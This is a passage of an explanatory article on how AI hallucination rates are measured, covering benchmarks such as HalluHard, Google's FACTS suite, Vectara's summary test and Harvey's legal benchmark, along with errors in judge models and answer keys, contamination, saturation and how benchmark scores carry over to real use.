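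Web search mainly reduced citations to sources that don't exist or don't match the citation. On the research questions, the share of claims with such citations fell from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2 and from 38.6% to 7.0% for Claude. Subtracting these figures from the overall rates gives the share of claims that cited a real source that didn't support them. With search, this share fell from about 45% to 23% for Claude but barely changed for GPT-5.2, from about 47% to 46%.

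Fan and colleagues suggest two reasons. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the search results, so the models may have cited papers they had not read in full. Claude also cited encyclopedias more often, while GPT-5.2 cited research papers more often. Claude's advantage may therefore come partly from choosing sources that are easier to read.

Errors also carried over from one turn to the next. In the three subjects with citations, hallucination rates tended to rise as the conversation went on, and between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references from the first turn reappeared later. A model receives the whole conversation each time it answers, including its own mistakes. In programming, hallucination rates tended to fall, probably because the conversations started with broad requests and narrowed to fixing a particular function.

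More reasoning did not reliably help. On legal cases, GPT-5.2's rate was 46.4% with reasoning switched off, 28.8% at the low setting, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Claude's rate was about 45% at every setting. At higher settings both models cited more sources and made more claims, which gave them more chances to be wrong.

A side experiment with 350 short questions helps explain why models have so much trouble with little-known facts. Some questions were about things the researchers had made up, such as the height of "Mount Everbriar", and others were about real but obscure papers and artworks. The models were more likely to abstain when the item was made up. Fan and colleagues think that an obscure but real item leaves some trace in the training data, which makes a model more likely to guess but gives it too little information to guess correctly.

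The HalluHard rates are best understood as the chance that someone who follows a citation on a difficult subject will not find what the chatbot led them to expect. A rate of 30% does not mean that 30% of the claims were false, because the marking is very strict. A true statement fails if the citation gives the wrong year or if the source supports only part of it. However, the software extracts only claims with citations, so it does not count false statements without them.

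### Answers based on a supplied document

When the user supplies the document, the tester doesn't have to search for evidence. FACTS Grounding, one of the four tests in Google's FACTS suite, works this way. (FACTS Parametric, the test of recall from memory described in the previous section, is another of the four.) The documents run up to 32,000 tokens (word fragments), very roughly 24,000 English words, and cover fields such as finance, medicine and law. People wrote a request for each document, for example to summarise a study's findings on complications in pregnancy, and the model is told to use only that document.

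Cheng and colleagues use two judge models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, and average their scores. An answer, however long, passes only if every claim that needs support has it.

With this rule alone, vague answers would pass. If a user asks for the main reasons that a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, a model could reply that the company "faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue". The document fully supports that reply, but the reply gives none of the reasons. The judges therefore also decide whether the answer properly addresses the request, and an evasive answer fails even if it is fully grounded.

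At the launch in December 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score, 74.2%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash at 69.9% and GPT-5 at 69.6%. OpenAI's o3 scored 36.2%. Even the leading model failed about a quarter of the time, although it had all the information it needed. Some of those failures were evasions rather than false statements, and the combined score doesn't separate the two.

Vectara, a company that sells software for building chatbots on top of business documents, runs a simpler test. It gives each model more than 7,700 articles and asks for a summary of each, based only on the text and no longer than a fifth of the original. The articles, which Vectara keeps private, range from news stories to technical manuals, and some are as long as 32,000 tokens. Vectara's own detection model, HHEM, scores each summary from 0 to 1, and any summary that scores below 0.5 counts as a hallucination.

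Vectara's hallucination rate is the share of completed summaries that fall below this threshold. As with attempted accuracy, a model can lower its rate by declining the hardest articles. To let readers spot this, Vectara also publishes the answer rate, the share of articles that the model summarised. Vectara's launch ranking left out models with answer rates below 95%.

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, had the lowest rate, at 3.3%. The much more capable Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%. Rates were higher for complex articles and tended to rise with length.

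The small model doesn't necessarily write better summaries, because Vectara doesn't grade whether a summary includes the article's main points. A model that copied a few unimportant sentences word for word should do very well. FACTS Grounding at least fails answers that don't address the request. Vectara also grades the test with its own product and sells a tool for correcting the errors it finds, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. Its ranking is useful for finding models that add information that isn't in the source text, but a buyer should also read some of the summaries.

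### Questions that need a search, and questions about pictures

FACTS Search tests whether a model can find answers that take several steps to reach. It has 1,884 questions, each with a short answer. In one, the model has to name the earliest film written by the creator of *The Sopranos*. It must identify the creator, find a list of films and compare the dates, which leads to *Grave of the Vampire*. In another, it has to add up three boxers' birth years (5821).

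Every model uses the same search engine, Brave, so differences in the scores come from how well the models search and interpret the results. The researchers removed every question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without search, which probably made the set slightly harder for Google's models than for others.

Gemini 3 Pro answered 83.8% of the questions correctly, GPT-5 77.7% and Claude Opus 4.5 73.2%. But Claude declined to answer 16.9%, compared with 9.1% for GPT-5 and 4.4% for Gemini. Claude therefore got 9.9% of all questions wrong, Gemini 11.8% and GPT-5 13.2%. Claude had the lowest accuracy but made the fewest errors, so accuracy alone doesn't show how often a model is wrong, as was also true for questions answered from memory.

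A correct answer on FACTS Search also doesn't show that the model cited a page that supports it, because the judge is given only the question, the reply and the expected answer. HalluHard checks the citation, but not whether the answer is complete. A company that wants a chatbot to do research would need both kinds of test.

FACTS Multimodal consists of about 1,500 questions about images. For each question, people wrote a list of facts and marked some as essential. A judge model then gives each answer two verdicts. The answer passes on coverage if it includes enough of the essential facts, with the cut-off set at half. It passes on no-contradiction if nothing in it conflicts with the list, the image or common knowledge. An answer is accurate only if it passes both. The two verdicts are similar to recall and precision, except that one contradiction is enough to fail the answer.

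One image shows a mural of the first nine letters of the alphabet, with the H and I in yellow to spell "hi". A model described it well and included all four essential facts, but failed because it said the artist's signature was in white text when it was in black. Under this standard, getting the colour of a signature wrong counts as much as getting the dose wrong in the paracetamol example.

GPT-5 avoided contradictions in more of its answers than Gemini 3 Pro (64.7% against 57.3%), but Gemini scored higher on coverage (68.4% against 59.9%). Their overall accuracy was similar, at 44.1% for GPT-5 and 46.1% for Gemini, and no model reached 50%.

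### What an average over four abilities hides

Google combines the four tests into one number, the FACTS Score, which is their plain average:

FACTS Score = (Grounding + Multimodal + Parametric + Search) / 4

These were the results for six leading models at launch, in per cent:

| Model | FACTS Score | Grounding | Multimodal | Parametric | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8 | 69.0 | 46.1 | 76.4 | 83.8 |
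| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.1 | 74.2 | 46.9 | 63.2 | 63.9 |
| GPT-5 | 61.8 | 69.6 | 44.1 | 55.8 | 77.7 |
| Grok 4 | 53.6 | 54.7 | 25.7 | 58.6 | 75.3 |
| o3 | 52.0 | 36.2 | 39.9 | 57.1 | 74.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.3 | 62.1 | 39.2 | 30.6 | 73.2 |

O3 and Claude Opus 4.5 have almost the same FACTS Score, but o3 was far better at answering questions from memory, while Claude was far better at keeping to a document. An insurer that wanted a chatbot to answer questions about its policies would have little use for the memory score. If it averaged only the Grounding and Search scores, Claude would get 67.7 and o3 55.5.

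An average can also rise while one ability gets worse. Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025) highlights the progress from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro, which cut the error rate by 55% on Search and 35% on Parametric. But the Grounding score fell from 74.2% to 69.0% between the two models, so failures on that test rose by a fifth. Each score had a margin of error of about two percentage points, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. A company that used Gemini to summarise contracts and upgraded because of the better FACTS Score might have got faulty summaries more often.

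The equal weights have no particular justification beyond simplicity, and Cheng and colleagues recommend looking at the four tests separately. A buyer can easily do so, since Google publishes all four scores. A sensible buyer would set a minimum for each ability the job requires, because recalling facts accurately doesn't make up for misreading the customer's contract.

Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* raises a different concern, that Google built the suite and its own model came first. As safeguards, part of each test is private, other companies can submit models, and Kaggle, a platform for data-science competitions, runs the evaluations. However, Kaggle is not independent, because Google owns it. The Grounding results, at least, don't look like favouritism towards the newest product, since Gemini 3 Pro came behind two older Gemini models and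 GPT-5.

### When one hallucination cancels the whole task

A legal memo may draw on dozens of documents, and a client may act on any sentence in it. Harvey, a company that sells AI tools to law firms, released a benchmark for this kind of work in May 2026. The model receives an instruction and a file of client documents, and has to produce work for a lawyer to review (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026, *Introducing Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark*).

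LawNext's *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB, an Open-Source Long-Horizon Benchmark* (2026) describes an example task involving the fictional purchase of a software company for $458 million. The model must review eight major contracts and other papers, find the clauses that take effect if the company changes hands, assess the risks and draft a memo for the deal team and the board. The marking scheme has 57 criteria covering nine legal issues that Harvey planted in the documents. The model must meet all 57, because Harvey gives no partial credit.

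Artificial Analysis, which also runs AA-Omniscience, has its own version with 120 private tasks in 24 areas of law. Its *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) reports the first results, from July. Claude Fable 5 came first, passing 14.2% of the tasks, and 13 of the 28 models passed none. But most models met more than half of the individual criteria, and Claude Fable 5 met 93.6%.

That version had no separate check for invented statements, so a memo could meet every criterion and still include a clause that appeared in none of the contracts. In Harvey's studies with lawyers, hallucinations were a major factor in which drafts the lawyers preferred. The current version, described in Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, therefore checks every piece of work against the source documents. A hallucination is "material" if it would mislead a reader on a point of substance, and minor if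 it is an error that probably wouldn't affect the legal interpretation. Only material hallucinations affect the score.

Three judge models grade each task. If *k* of them find that the work meets every criterion, then

credit for the task = *k*/3 if there is no material hallucination, and 0 if there is one

The final score is the average credit over all 120 tasks. A memo that satisfies two of the three judges gets a credit of 0.67, or zero if it misstates a key term of a contract.

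In early December 2026 OpenAI's Astra for Law 6.2 ranked first with 20.8%. It met 94.4% of the criteria and had 0.03 material hallucinations per task, or about four in the whole test. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 ranked tenth with 8.9%. It met slightly more of the criteria, 96.0%, but had 1.68 material hallucinations per task, or about 200 in total. Muse Spark would have ranked above Astra if only the share of criteria met had counted. Claude Fable 5.2, which leads AA-Omniscience, came thirteenth with 7.2% and 0.75 material hallucinations per task, so a model that can recall many facts may still misreport the documents it is given.

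The number of material hallucinations is a better guide to factual reliability than the headline score, because a model can score low on this benchmark without making things up. Astra for Law's four hallucinations can have cancelled the credit for at most four of its 120 tasks, or about 3%. Nearly all of the credit it lost was for work that failed to meet some criterion, for example by missing an issue.

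Whether all-or-nothing marking is fair depends on what happens to the work afterwards. If a lawyer is going to revise the memo, a draft that misses one point out of 57 could still save hours. Artificial Analysis also publishes a near-pass rate, which allows one or two missed criteria but still gives no credit to work that contains a material hallucination. This seems a reasonable compromise, because an experienced lawyer may notice that a memo leaves out a standard issue, but she has to go back to the contract to discover that a plausible clause is invented.

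## Errors in the graders and the answer keys

Judge models produce nearly all of these scores, because few testers could afford to have people mark thousands of answers for every new model. Judge models make mistakes, and so do the people who write answer keys. Readers of a published error rate can't tell these mistakes from errors by the model being tested.

### Checking a judge against people

To validate a judge, testers ask people to label a sample of answers, run the judge on the same sample and compare the results. They can then calculate precision and recall, which in this case describe how well the judge finds wrong answers:

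precision = wrong answers flagged / all answers flagged

recall = wrong answers flagged / all wrong answers

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A judge with low precision raises many false alarms, and one with low recall misses many errors. F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high.

In *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026) asked 29 models for a biography of himself, marked the false statements by hand and then tested whether five judge models could find them. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro each found 87.5% of the errors, but precision was 65% for GPT-5.2 and 99% for Gemini, giving F1 scores of 0.74 and 0.93. GPT-4o mini scored only 0.29. The judges received a list of known errors and only had to spot them in the text, which made the task fairly easy and meant they could not discover errors that nobody had noticed yet.

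Grading is harder in Google's FACTS tests. Cheng and colleagues report the judges' quality as macro F1, the average of two F1 scores, one for finding answers that should fail and one for those that should pass. On a scale of 0 to 100, the judge for image questions scored 72.3 on coverage and 78.2 on contradictions. The best judge of whether an answer kept to a supplied document scored only 65.3.

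Macro F1 is more informative here than simple agreement with people. The published percentages imply that people found 252 of the 320 answers in the grounding sample acceptable and 68 ungrounded. A judge that passed every answer would agree with them 79% of the time while catching no ungrounded answers. Gemini 1.5 Pro had the highest agreement of the judges tested, 81%, but caught only 10 of the 68 ungrounded answers. Google chose Gemini 2.5 Flash, which caught 33 but wrongly failed 42 of the acceptable answers, and GPT-5, which caught 46 but wrongly failed 69.

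### How judge errors distort an error rate

The size of the distortion depends on the judge's sensitivity and specificity, both measured in the validation. Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of wrong answers that the judge flags. Specificity is the share of acceptable answers that it passes. The FACTS contradiction judge has a sensitivity of 0.783 and a specificity of 0.823.

Suppose a model writes 1,000 answers, of which 40 contain a contradiction. The judge flags about 31 of those 40, but it also flags about 170 of the other 960. It therefore reports an error rate of 20% when the true rate is 4%. In general,

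observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving this for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this formula, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for screening tests. With the FACTS judge, an observed error rate of 40% implies a true rate of about 37%, but an observed rate of 20% implies only about 4%. A model that never contradicted anything would still appear to have an error rate of 17.7%.

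The same problem affects the grounding test. If the validation sample is typical, the test's two judges would wrongly fail 22% of fully grounded answers on average. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which led the test, failed 26% of the time, so many of its failures may have been the judges' mistakes.

A judge's errors can also make a model look better than it is. When more than about 45% of answers contain a contradiction, the FACTS judge misses more contradictions than it wrongly reports, so the observed rate is too low. These errors also make models look more alike. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had observed contradiction rates of 35% and 43%, a gap of 8 percentage points. The formula corrects the rates to 29% and 41%, a gap of 12 points.

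Low error rates are the hardest to measure. When almost every answer is right, most of the judge's flags are false alarms, so a small error in the estimate of its specificity can change the corrected rate substantially. An observed error rate of 20% would imply a true rate of zero if the FACTS judge's specificity were 0.80 instead of 0.823, and a true rate of 8% if it were 0.85.

Testers rarely know the specificity that precisely. Suppose testers have human labels for 100 answers with contradictions and 100 without. By Lee and colleagues' formula for a 95% confidence interval, an observed rate of 20% would be consistent with a true rate from zero to roughly 15%, however many answers the judge marks. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot sample first, then spending the remaining effort on whichever kind of answer contributes more uncertainty. For a low error rate, that means labelling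 more right answers.

A better judge reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, a 2026 study of AI reviews of scientific papers, used GPT-5.4 to sort pairs of review items into similar and not similar, with a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968. If a judge were that accurate at finding factual errors, an observed error rate of 5% would mean a true rate of about 2%. The GPT-5 models' error rate on LongFact is only about 1%. A judge that wrongly flagged one true claim in a hundred would produce the same figure for a model that made no errors.

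Conversely, a judge that misses most errors understates the error rate. *Catching One in Five* (2026) considers a judge with a sensitivity of about 0.2. If it raised no false alarms and reported a 10% error rate, the true rate would be about 50%. This is a rough illustration, because the 0.2 is the share of error patterns caught, not of individual errors. Still, a report of almost no errors is worth little unless someone has checked how many the judge misses.

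### One correction for every model

The formula assumes that the judge makes mistakes at the same rate on every model's answers. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this by comparing two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on exam questions with known answers. In biology, Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen's, but the judge, Mistral Large, scored Gemma 12.7 points lower. Correcting the scores with the same sensitivity and specificity for both models widened that gap to 33 points, with a confidence interval that excluded the true difference.

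The correction made things worse because the judge marked Gemma's answers much less accurately than Qwen's. The correction divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. This value was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and 0.09 for Gemma's. Dividing by a small number magnifies any mismatch between the judge's assumed and actual error rates.

Correcting each model separately avoided the confident mistake, but the interval for the difference ran from 64 points in Qwen's favour to 53 in Gemma's. Fiedler had more success with PPI++, which starts from people's marks on a sample of each model's answers and uses the judge's marks to refine them. It put Gemma ahead, but by about 15 points instead of 4.8. On mathematics questions, where the two models were practically tied, the shared correction put Gemma 9 points behind, even though the judge showed no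 clear difference in quality between the two. Fiedler therefore recommends publishing the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each model, with confidence intervals.

Google publishes only one set of validation figures for its image judge, and they don't fit every model. The judge passed 64.2% of the answers that people thought covered enough of the essential facts, and failed 82.6% of those they thought did not. Even a model with perfect coverage should therefore score only about 64%, but Gemini 3 Pro scored 68.4%, which the formula corrects to an impossible 109%. Either the validation sample was too small, or the judge is more lenient with Gemini 3 Pro's answers than with those in the sample. So the corrected contradiction rates given above for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro are only illustrations.

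### Marking true additions as errors

A judge can also apply the wrong standard. Suppose the question is what colour the sky is on a clear day, and the answer key is "Blue". A model replies that it is blue, specifically a shade called cerulean. The reply is factually correct but not fully faithful to the key, which doesn't include cerulean.

Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, measured how often judges confuse the two standards. They put 300 questions from three well-known sets to three small models, and a person labelled all 900 answers for factual correctness, looking facts up where the key was not enough. By this standard, 401 answers contained a hallucination and 499 did not. Seven judge models then labelled the same answers under different instructions. One prompt defined a hallucination as any claim that the reference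 answer did not support. Another told the judge to flag only contradictions and false details. These were the results for three of the judges:

| Judge | False alarms, faithfulness prompt | False alarms, factual prompt | Missed errors, faithfulness prompt | Missed errors, factual prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 381 | 76 | 4 | 47 |
| GPT-5 mini | 255 | 58 | 15 | 66 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84 | 54 | 43 | 58 |

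GPT-5.4 graded the same answers with both prompts. It put the hallucination rate at 86% with the faithfulness prompt and at 48% with the factual one, which was close to the human figure of 45%. GPT-5.4 arguably followed the faithfulness prompt correctly, since its instructions were to treat the reference as the truth and use no outside knowledge. The mistake was using that prompt to measure factual correctness.

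A further experiment supports this explanation. When the researchers removed the extra material from answers, the share of correct answers flagged under the faithfulness prompt fell from 52.9% to 23.2%. The factual prompt was better, but Llama 3 8B, a small model, still missed 117 of the 153 hallucinations in one model's answers when it used that prompt.

Faithfulness is the right standard for a summary of a supplied document, where the user wants nothing added. For general questions, it lowers the scores of models that give more detail. Anyone comparing two published hallucination rates should therefore check which standard each judge applied.

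The human labels are not perfect either. A second person labelled 300 of the answers independently and agreed with the first on 90.3% of them. That is good agreement for this kind of work, but the two people still reached different verdicts on 29 answers while following the same written instructions. A difference of a few points between two models could therefore depend on who did the labelling.

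### When the answer key is wrong

When a label in the answer key is wrong, a model can be marked down for a correct answer. This matters most for models that score near the top of a benchmark, because mistakes in the key may account for a large share of their remaining errors. Wrong labels also lower a judge's measured accuracy in validation, because its correct verdicts are counted as errors when they disagree with those labels.

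*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) examines the labels in two older sets of news summaries, QAGS-C and SummEval. Each label recorded whether a summary contained anything that the article did not support. The researchers had GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash check the same summaries, and two people then reviewed cases where the label and the two models did not all agree. They reviewed all 41 such cases in QAGS-C and the first 100 of the 242 in SummEval.

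When GPT-5 mini and Gemini both disagreed with the original label, the reviewers sided with the models in 71% of cases in QAGS-C (15 of 21) and 87% in SummEval (55 of 63). When only one model disagreed, the reviewers seldom sided with GPT-5 mini but sided with Gemini in about three-quarters of cases. With the new labels, Gemini's accuracy on QAGS-C rose from 88% to 96%.

These figures probably overstate how often the labels were wrong. Both reviewers had helped write the study, and they saw the models' reasons before deciding. If they still disagreed after discussion, the original label, the two models and the two reviewers each got one vote, so two models that agreed needed only one reviewer to win. However, nobody reviewed the cases where the label and both models agreed, so the figures exclude any mistakes they shared. The study is good evidence that these labels contain errors, but a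 fairer estimate would need reviewers who could not see which verdict came from a model.

### A new grader for the same models

Testers also replace their graders from time to time, which can change scores even though the tested models have not changed. On August 6, 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) made GPT-5.6 Luna the grader for three of its tests, including AA-Omniscience and Humanity's Last Exam. Luna replaced three older graders, including GPT-4o, and the company says it chose Luna because its grades agree strongly with human judgment. Most models' scores on the company's overall index moved by less than a point, but the score of Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 rose by 2.7 points. Someone comparing the July and August figures could mistake that increase for a modest upgrade to the model.

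The same update also introduced a new version of a banking test, with revised tasks and corrections to its own grading, so the changes in the index don't reflect the new judge alone. In the later revision of AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis changed the questions themselves. A tester can isolate the effect of a new judge by having the old and new judges mark the same saved answers, so that any difference comes from the grading.

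Running a test again can also change the score, because a model may answer differently the second time. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its announcement gave the model's hallucination rate as 4.2%, then 2%, then 4.2% again within about a day. According to *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026), the company said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact version of the model, the software around it and the particular run. An engineer at Snorkel AI added that a judge can give different marks to the same answer. OpenAI did not say which of these causes applied to the hallucination rate. Two Stanford researchers noted that its technical report didn't give the number of questions, which outsiders need to tell whether chance could explain a change from 4.2% to 2%.

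### Judges that favour their own family

Many judges come from the same companies as the models they grade. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this affects their verdicts, using four families of open-weight models: Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi. Judges from every family compared pairs of answers from all four, giving 9,312 verdicts. No judge graded its own answers; those from its own family came from a model of a different size.

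A judge may score its own family's answers higher because they are better, so the researchers compared how different judges scored the same answers. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0% support, while the other three judges gave them 54.4% on average, a difference of 7.6 points. All four families showed such a preference, ranging from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma. Familiar wording seems to be part of the reason. Text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to it per word fragment, and adjusting for this reduced the effect by 61%.

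The judges also often favoured whichever answer came first. Swapping the order changed the winner in 55.4% of pairs. A tester can deal with this by running each comparison in both orders and counting a reversal as a tie, as Awuni and colleagues did. The study used fairly old models and asked which answer was better overall, so it doesn't show how biased a current judge's factual verdicts would be.

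In a test on medical questions, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that every model acting as a judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Concealing the models' identities removed only about 8% of this bias.

The usual remedy for judges that favour their own company's models is a panel of judges from different companies, like the Google and OpenAI pair that grades FACTS Grounding. Averaging their verdicts halves any favouritism by either judge, but a Google or OpenAI model would still get half the benefit, while a model from Anthropic or xAI would get none. The previous version of the test also had a Claude judge, which would have spread the benefit more evenly. There is no direct evidence that the current judges favour their own companies' models on this test, and OpenAI's o3 came near the bottom, so any favouritism is not the main influence on the ranking.

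Panels matter less when the judge only compares a short answer with a key. For FACTS Parametric, Google uses a single judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and averages three grades from it. A mixed panel of Gemini, o3 and Grok 4 produced the same ranking.

Some panels divide the items among the judges instead of having them all vote on each one. In AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects, Artificial Analysis assigns each item on the marking scheme to one judge from a panel of three, and that judge marks the item for every model. No single company's judge therefore decides the whole score, but a judge's mistake goes uncorrected because no other judge marks the same item.

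Voting can correct individual mistakes if the judges make different ones. When three judges are each wrong on 10% of answers, the majority is wrong on only 2.8% if their errors are independent, but still on 10% if all three are wrong on the same answers. Judges trained on similar text are likely to share some misconceptions, so a tester has to validate the panel's combined verdict against human labels, just as with a single judge.

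## How far a benchmark score carries over to real use

A benchmark score measures only how well a model answers the questions in the benchmark, even if the grader and the answer key are perfect. Users will ask different questions and word them differently. They may get more wrong answers than the score suggests, for example because the model saw the test questions during training. They may also get fewer, because testers often choose questions that models get wrong.

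### Questions the model has seen before

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. A contaminated model can score well by repeating answers it saw in training, so its score shows little about how it would do on other questions. Contamination can happen by accident, because developers gather training text from the web, where many benchmarks are public. Developers try to filter out known test questions but can miss reworded copies. Roig (2025), in *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*, cites an experiment in which a fairly small model reached GPT-4's level after training on altered versions of leaked questions.

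The simplest defence against models learning a benchmark's questions is to keep some of them private. Models that have learned the public questions should score higher on those than on the private ones, so comparing the two scores also provides a check. Artificial Analysis made this comparison for 86 models when it launched AA-Omniscience v1.1 in October 2026. Net scores were on average 0.2 points lower on the public questions than on the private ones, and the correlation between the two was 0.991, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship.

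This is good evidence that the public questions don't inflate scores in general, but some models' scores could still be inflated. If ten of the 86 had gained five points each by training on the public questions, the average difference would have changed by only 0.6 points. The comparison also wouldn't detect a leak of the private questions, which testers have to send to the developer's servers when a model runs only there. Training a model intensively on the benchmark's topics would raise both its public and private scores without making it more reliable on other topics.

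Another defence is to test models on invented facts. Roig, who works for the company Kamiwaza AI, built a benchmark called RIKER that starts with a database of made-up information. For a set of leases, the database lists the landlords, tenants, rents and dates, and the clauses that each lease contains or lacks. Software then writes the leases from templates, varying the style and the order of the sections. The same people and companies recur across documents, as they would in a real firm's files. Because the database holds every fact, the software can calculate the right answer to a question such as how much rent one landlord collects in a month, and mark the reply without a judge model. Questions can also cover something that none of the documents contains, to test whether the model makes up an answer.

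RIKER tests models on generated documents containing invented facts, so a tester who fears a leak can generate a new set with different names and numbers. In tests of more than 30 models, the best answered over 80% of questions correctly when the documents came to 32,000 tokens, but did considerably worse with longer collections. Some models that were good at finding facts in the documents still made up facts that were not there. According to Roig, a system that fails on these documents will fail on real ones, but one that passes may still struggle with a badly drafted lease. Because the documents' facts are invented, RIKER also can't test what a model knows about the real world.

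Testers can ask about events that happened after the model's training data ends. *PRISM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes some of its questions from news reports and research abstracts from March to November 2025, which were too recent to be in the training data of most of the models tested. Such questions soon become less useful, because developers may well have trained later models on the same articles.

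### Questions that have become too easy

Saturation makes a score less informative even if nobody has trained on the test. Fan and colleagues report that GPT-5, with reasoning and web search, answered 95.1% of the SimpleQA questions correctly. The answer key is wrong for an estimated 3% of the questions, so a model that made no mistakes might score only about 97%, leaving about two points in which to measure further progress.

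SimpleQA asks for single facts that a search engine can usually find, so a score of 95% on it does not mean that chatbots with search are right 95% of the time. Models with search did much worse on HalluHard.

Testers can restore the differences between models' scores by removing easy questions, as Artificial Analysis did for AA-Omniscience v1.1, but this changes what the score means. Suppose a model answers 85% of 6,000 questions correctly, and the tester then removes 3,000 that it got right. Its score drops to 70% (2,100 out of 3,000), and the share of questions it fails doubles from 15% to 30%, although its answers haven't changed.

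A company can still run the discarded questions on every new version of its chatbot, because a sudden drop in accuracy on easy questions would be a clear sign that something had broken. If its customers mostly ask easy questions, the discarded half may even be more relevant than the half that was kept.

### The same question in other words

Benchmarks usually ask each question in one form. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) tested how much the form matters, using 16 open models and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They shuffled the answer options, shuffled the worked examples that came before the question, or had software paraphrase the text. They counted the questions on which a model's choice changed at least once.

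Rearranging the answer options on Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, left Llama 2 13B Chat's accuracy at about 35% but changed its choice on about 60% of the questions. Llama 3 8B Instruct had almost the same accuracy, but its choice changed on only 31%.

One question was about treating a pregnant woman being tested for Lyme disease. The basic version of Llama 3 8B chose different drugs depending on the order of the options. The Instruct version kept choosing tetracycline, which has known risks in pregnancy. An ordinary benchmark would mark both versions equally wrong. But a doctor who asked twice might notice the basic version's contradiction, while the Instruct version would repeat its dangerous answer.

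The 60% figure includes changes from one wrong option to another, so it is not the rate at which rewording turned right answers into wrong ones. On Med-HALT and TruthfulQA (questions about popular misconceptions), accuracy was typically 25–30%, while models answered 15–20% of questions both correctly and consistently. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) paraphrased factual and mathematical questions for 13 models. In the worst cases, answers to more than 23% of the questions switched between right and wrong, although overall accuracy usually changed only modestly.

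Ganesh and colleagues tested old, small models. Larger models are more consistent, but the problem hasn't disappeared. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026) compared models' answers to whole questions with their answers to the same questions broken into steps. On one set of multi-step questions, consistency reached only 59.7% even among the most accurate models tested.

Testers can ask each question in several wordings. They should report how many questions the model gets right every time and how many it gets wrong in the same way every time. An accuracy of 80% could mean that a model always answers four-fifths of the questions correctly and always gives the same wrong answers to the rest, or that it has an 80% chance of answering each question correctly. Asking again would expose errors only in the second case, where many of the answers would change.

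This also limits what hallucination detectors can do. Many detectors look for signs of uncertainty, such as low probabilities for the words in the answer or disagreement between repeated answers. Ganesh and colleagues tested four detection methods on three question sets. The average detector scores differed significantly between stable and unstable answers in 11 of the 12 combinations, but between right and wrong answers in only six. On TruthfulQA, none of the four methods significantly separated right answers from wrong ones. If a model has learned a popular myth from its training data, it can repeat the myth with no sign of uncertainty.

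The experiment compared averages, so the detectors may do better on individual answers. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* also found that agreement between a model's answers to different forms of a question was a strong sign of accuracy. Disagreement is therefore a useful warning, but catching an error that the model repeats in every form takes an outside source, which search can supply. When Ganesh and colleagues gave models passages from Wikipedia, errors fell overall, but paraphrases of the same question sometimes retrieved different passages and led to different answers.

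### Hard questions and tidy questions

The choice of questions can change an error rate more than the choice of model. Suppose a model gets 50 of 1,000 everyday questions wrong. To make a hard benchmark, a tester keeps only the 100 questions that several other models failed, which include 40 of the 50 this model got wrong. The model's error rate is 5% on the everyday questions and 40% on the benchmark. Google filtered FACTS Parametric in this way, so it is better for ranking models than for estimating everyday error rates.

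If a company knows what its users ask about, it can weight the results accordingly:

expected error share = *w*₁*e*₁ + *w*₂*e*₂ + …

To estimate a chatbot's overall error rate in use, multiply its error rate on each type of question by that type's share of users' questions, then add the results. If a model gets 2% of routine questions and 40% of obscure ones wrong, a service should expect 5.8% wrong answers when 10% of its users' questions are obscure, and 13.4% when 30% are. The calculation works only if the test questions of each type are typical of what users ask, which they are not if they were selected for difficulty. When the British consumer organisation Which? tested free chatbots on money matters, it instead used search trends to choose 15 common questions.

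Benchmark scores can also overstate how reliable a chatbot is in real use. Benchmark writers remove ambiguous questions because these can't be graded fairly with an answer key, but users ask ambiguous questions all the time. Many benchmarks also end each conversation after one answer, so they can't show whether an early mistake carries over into later answers, as happened in HalluHard.

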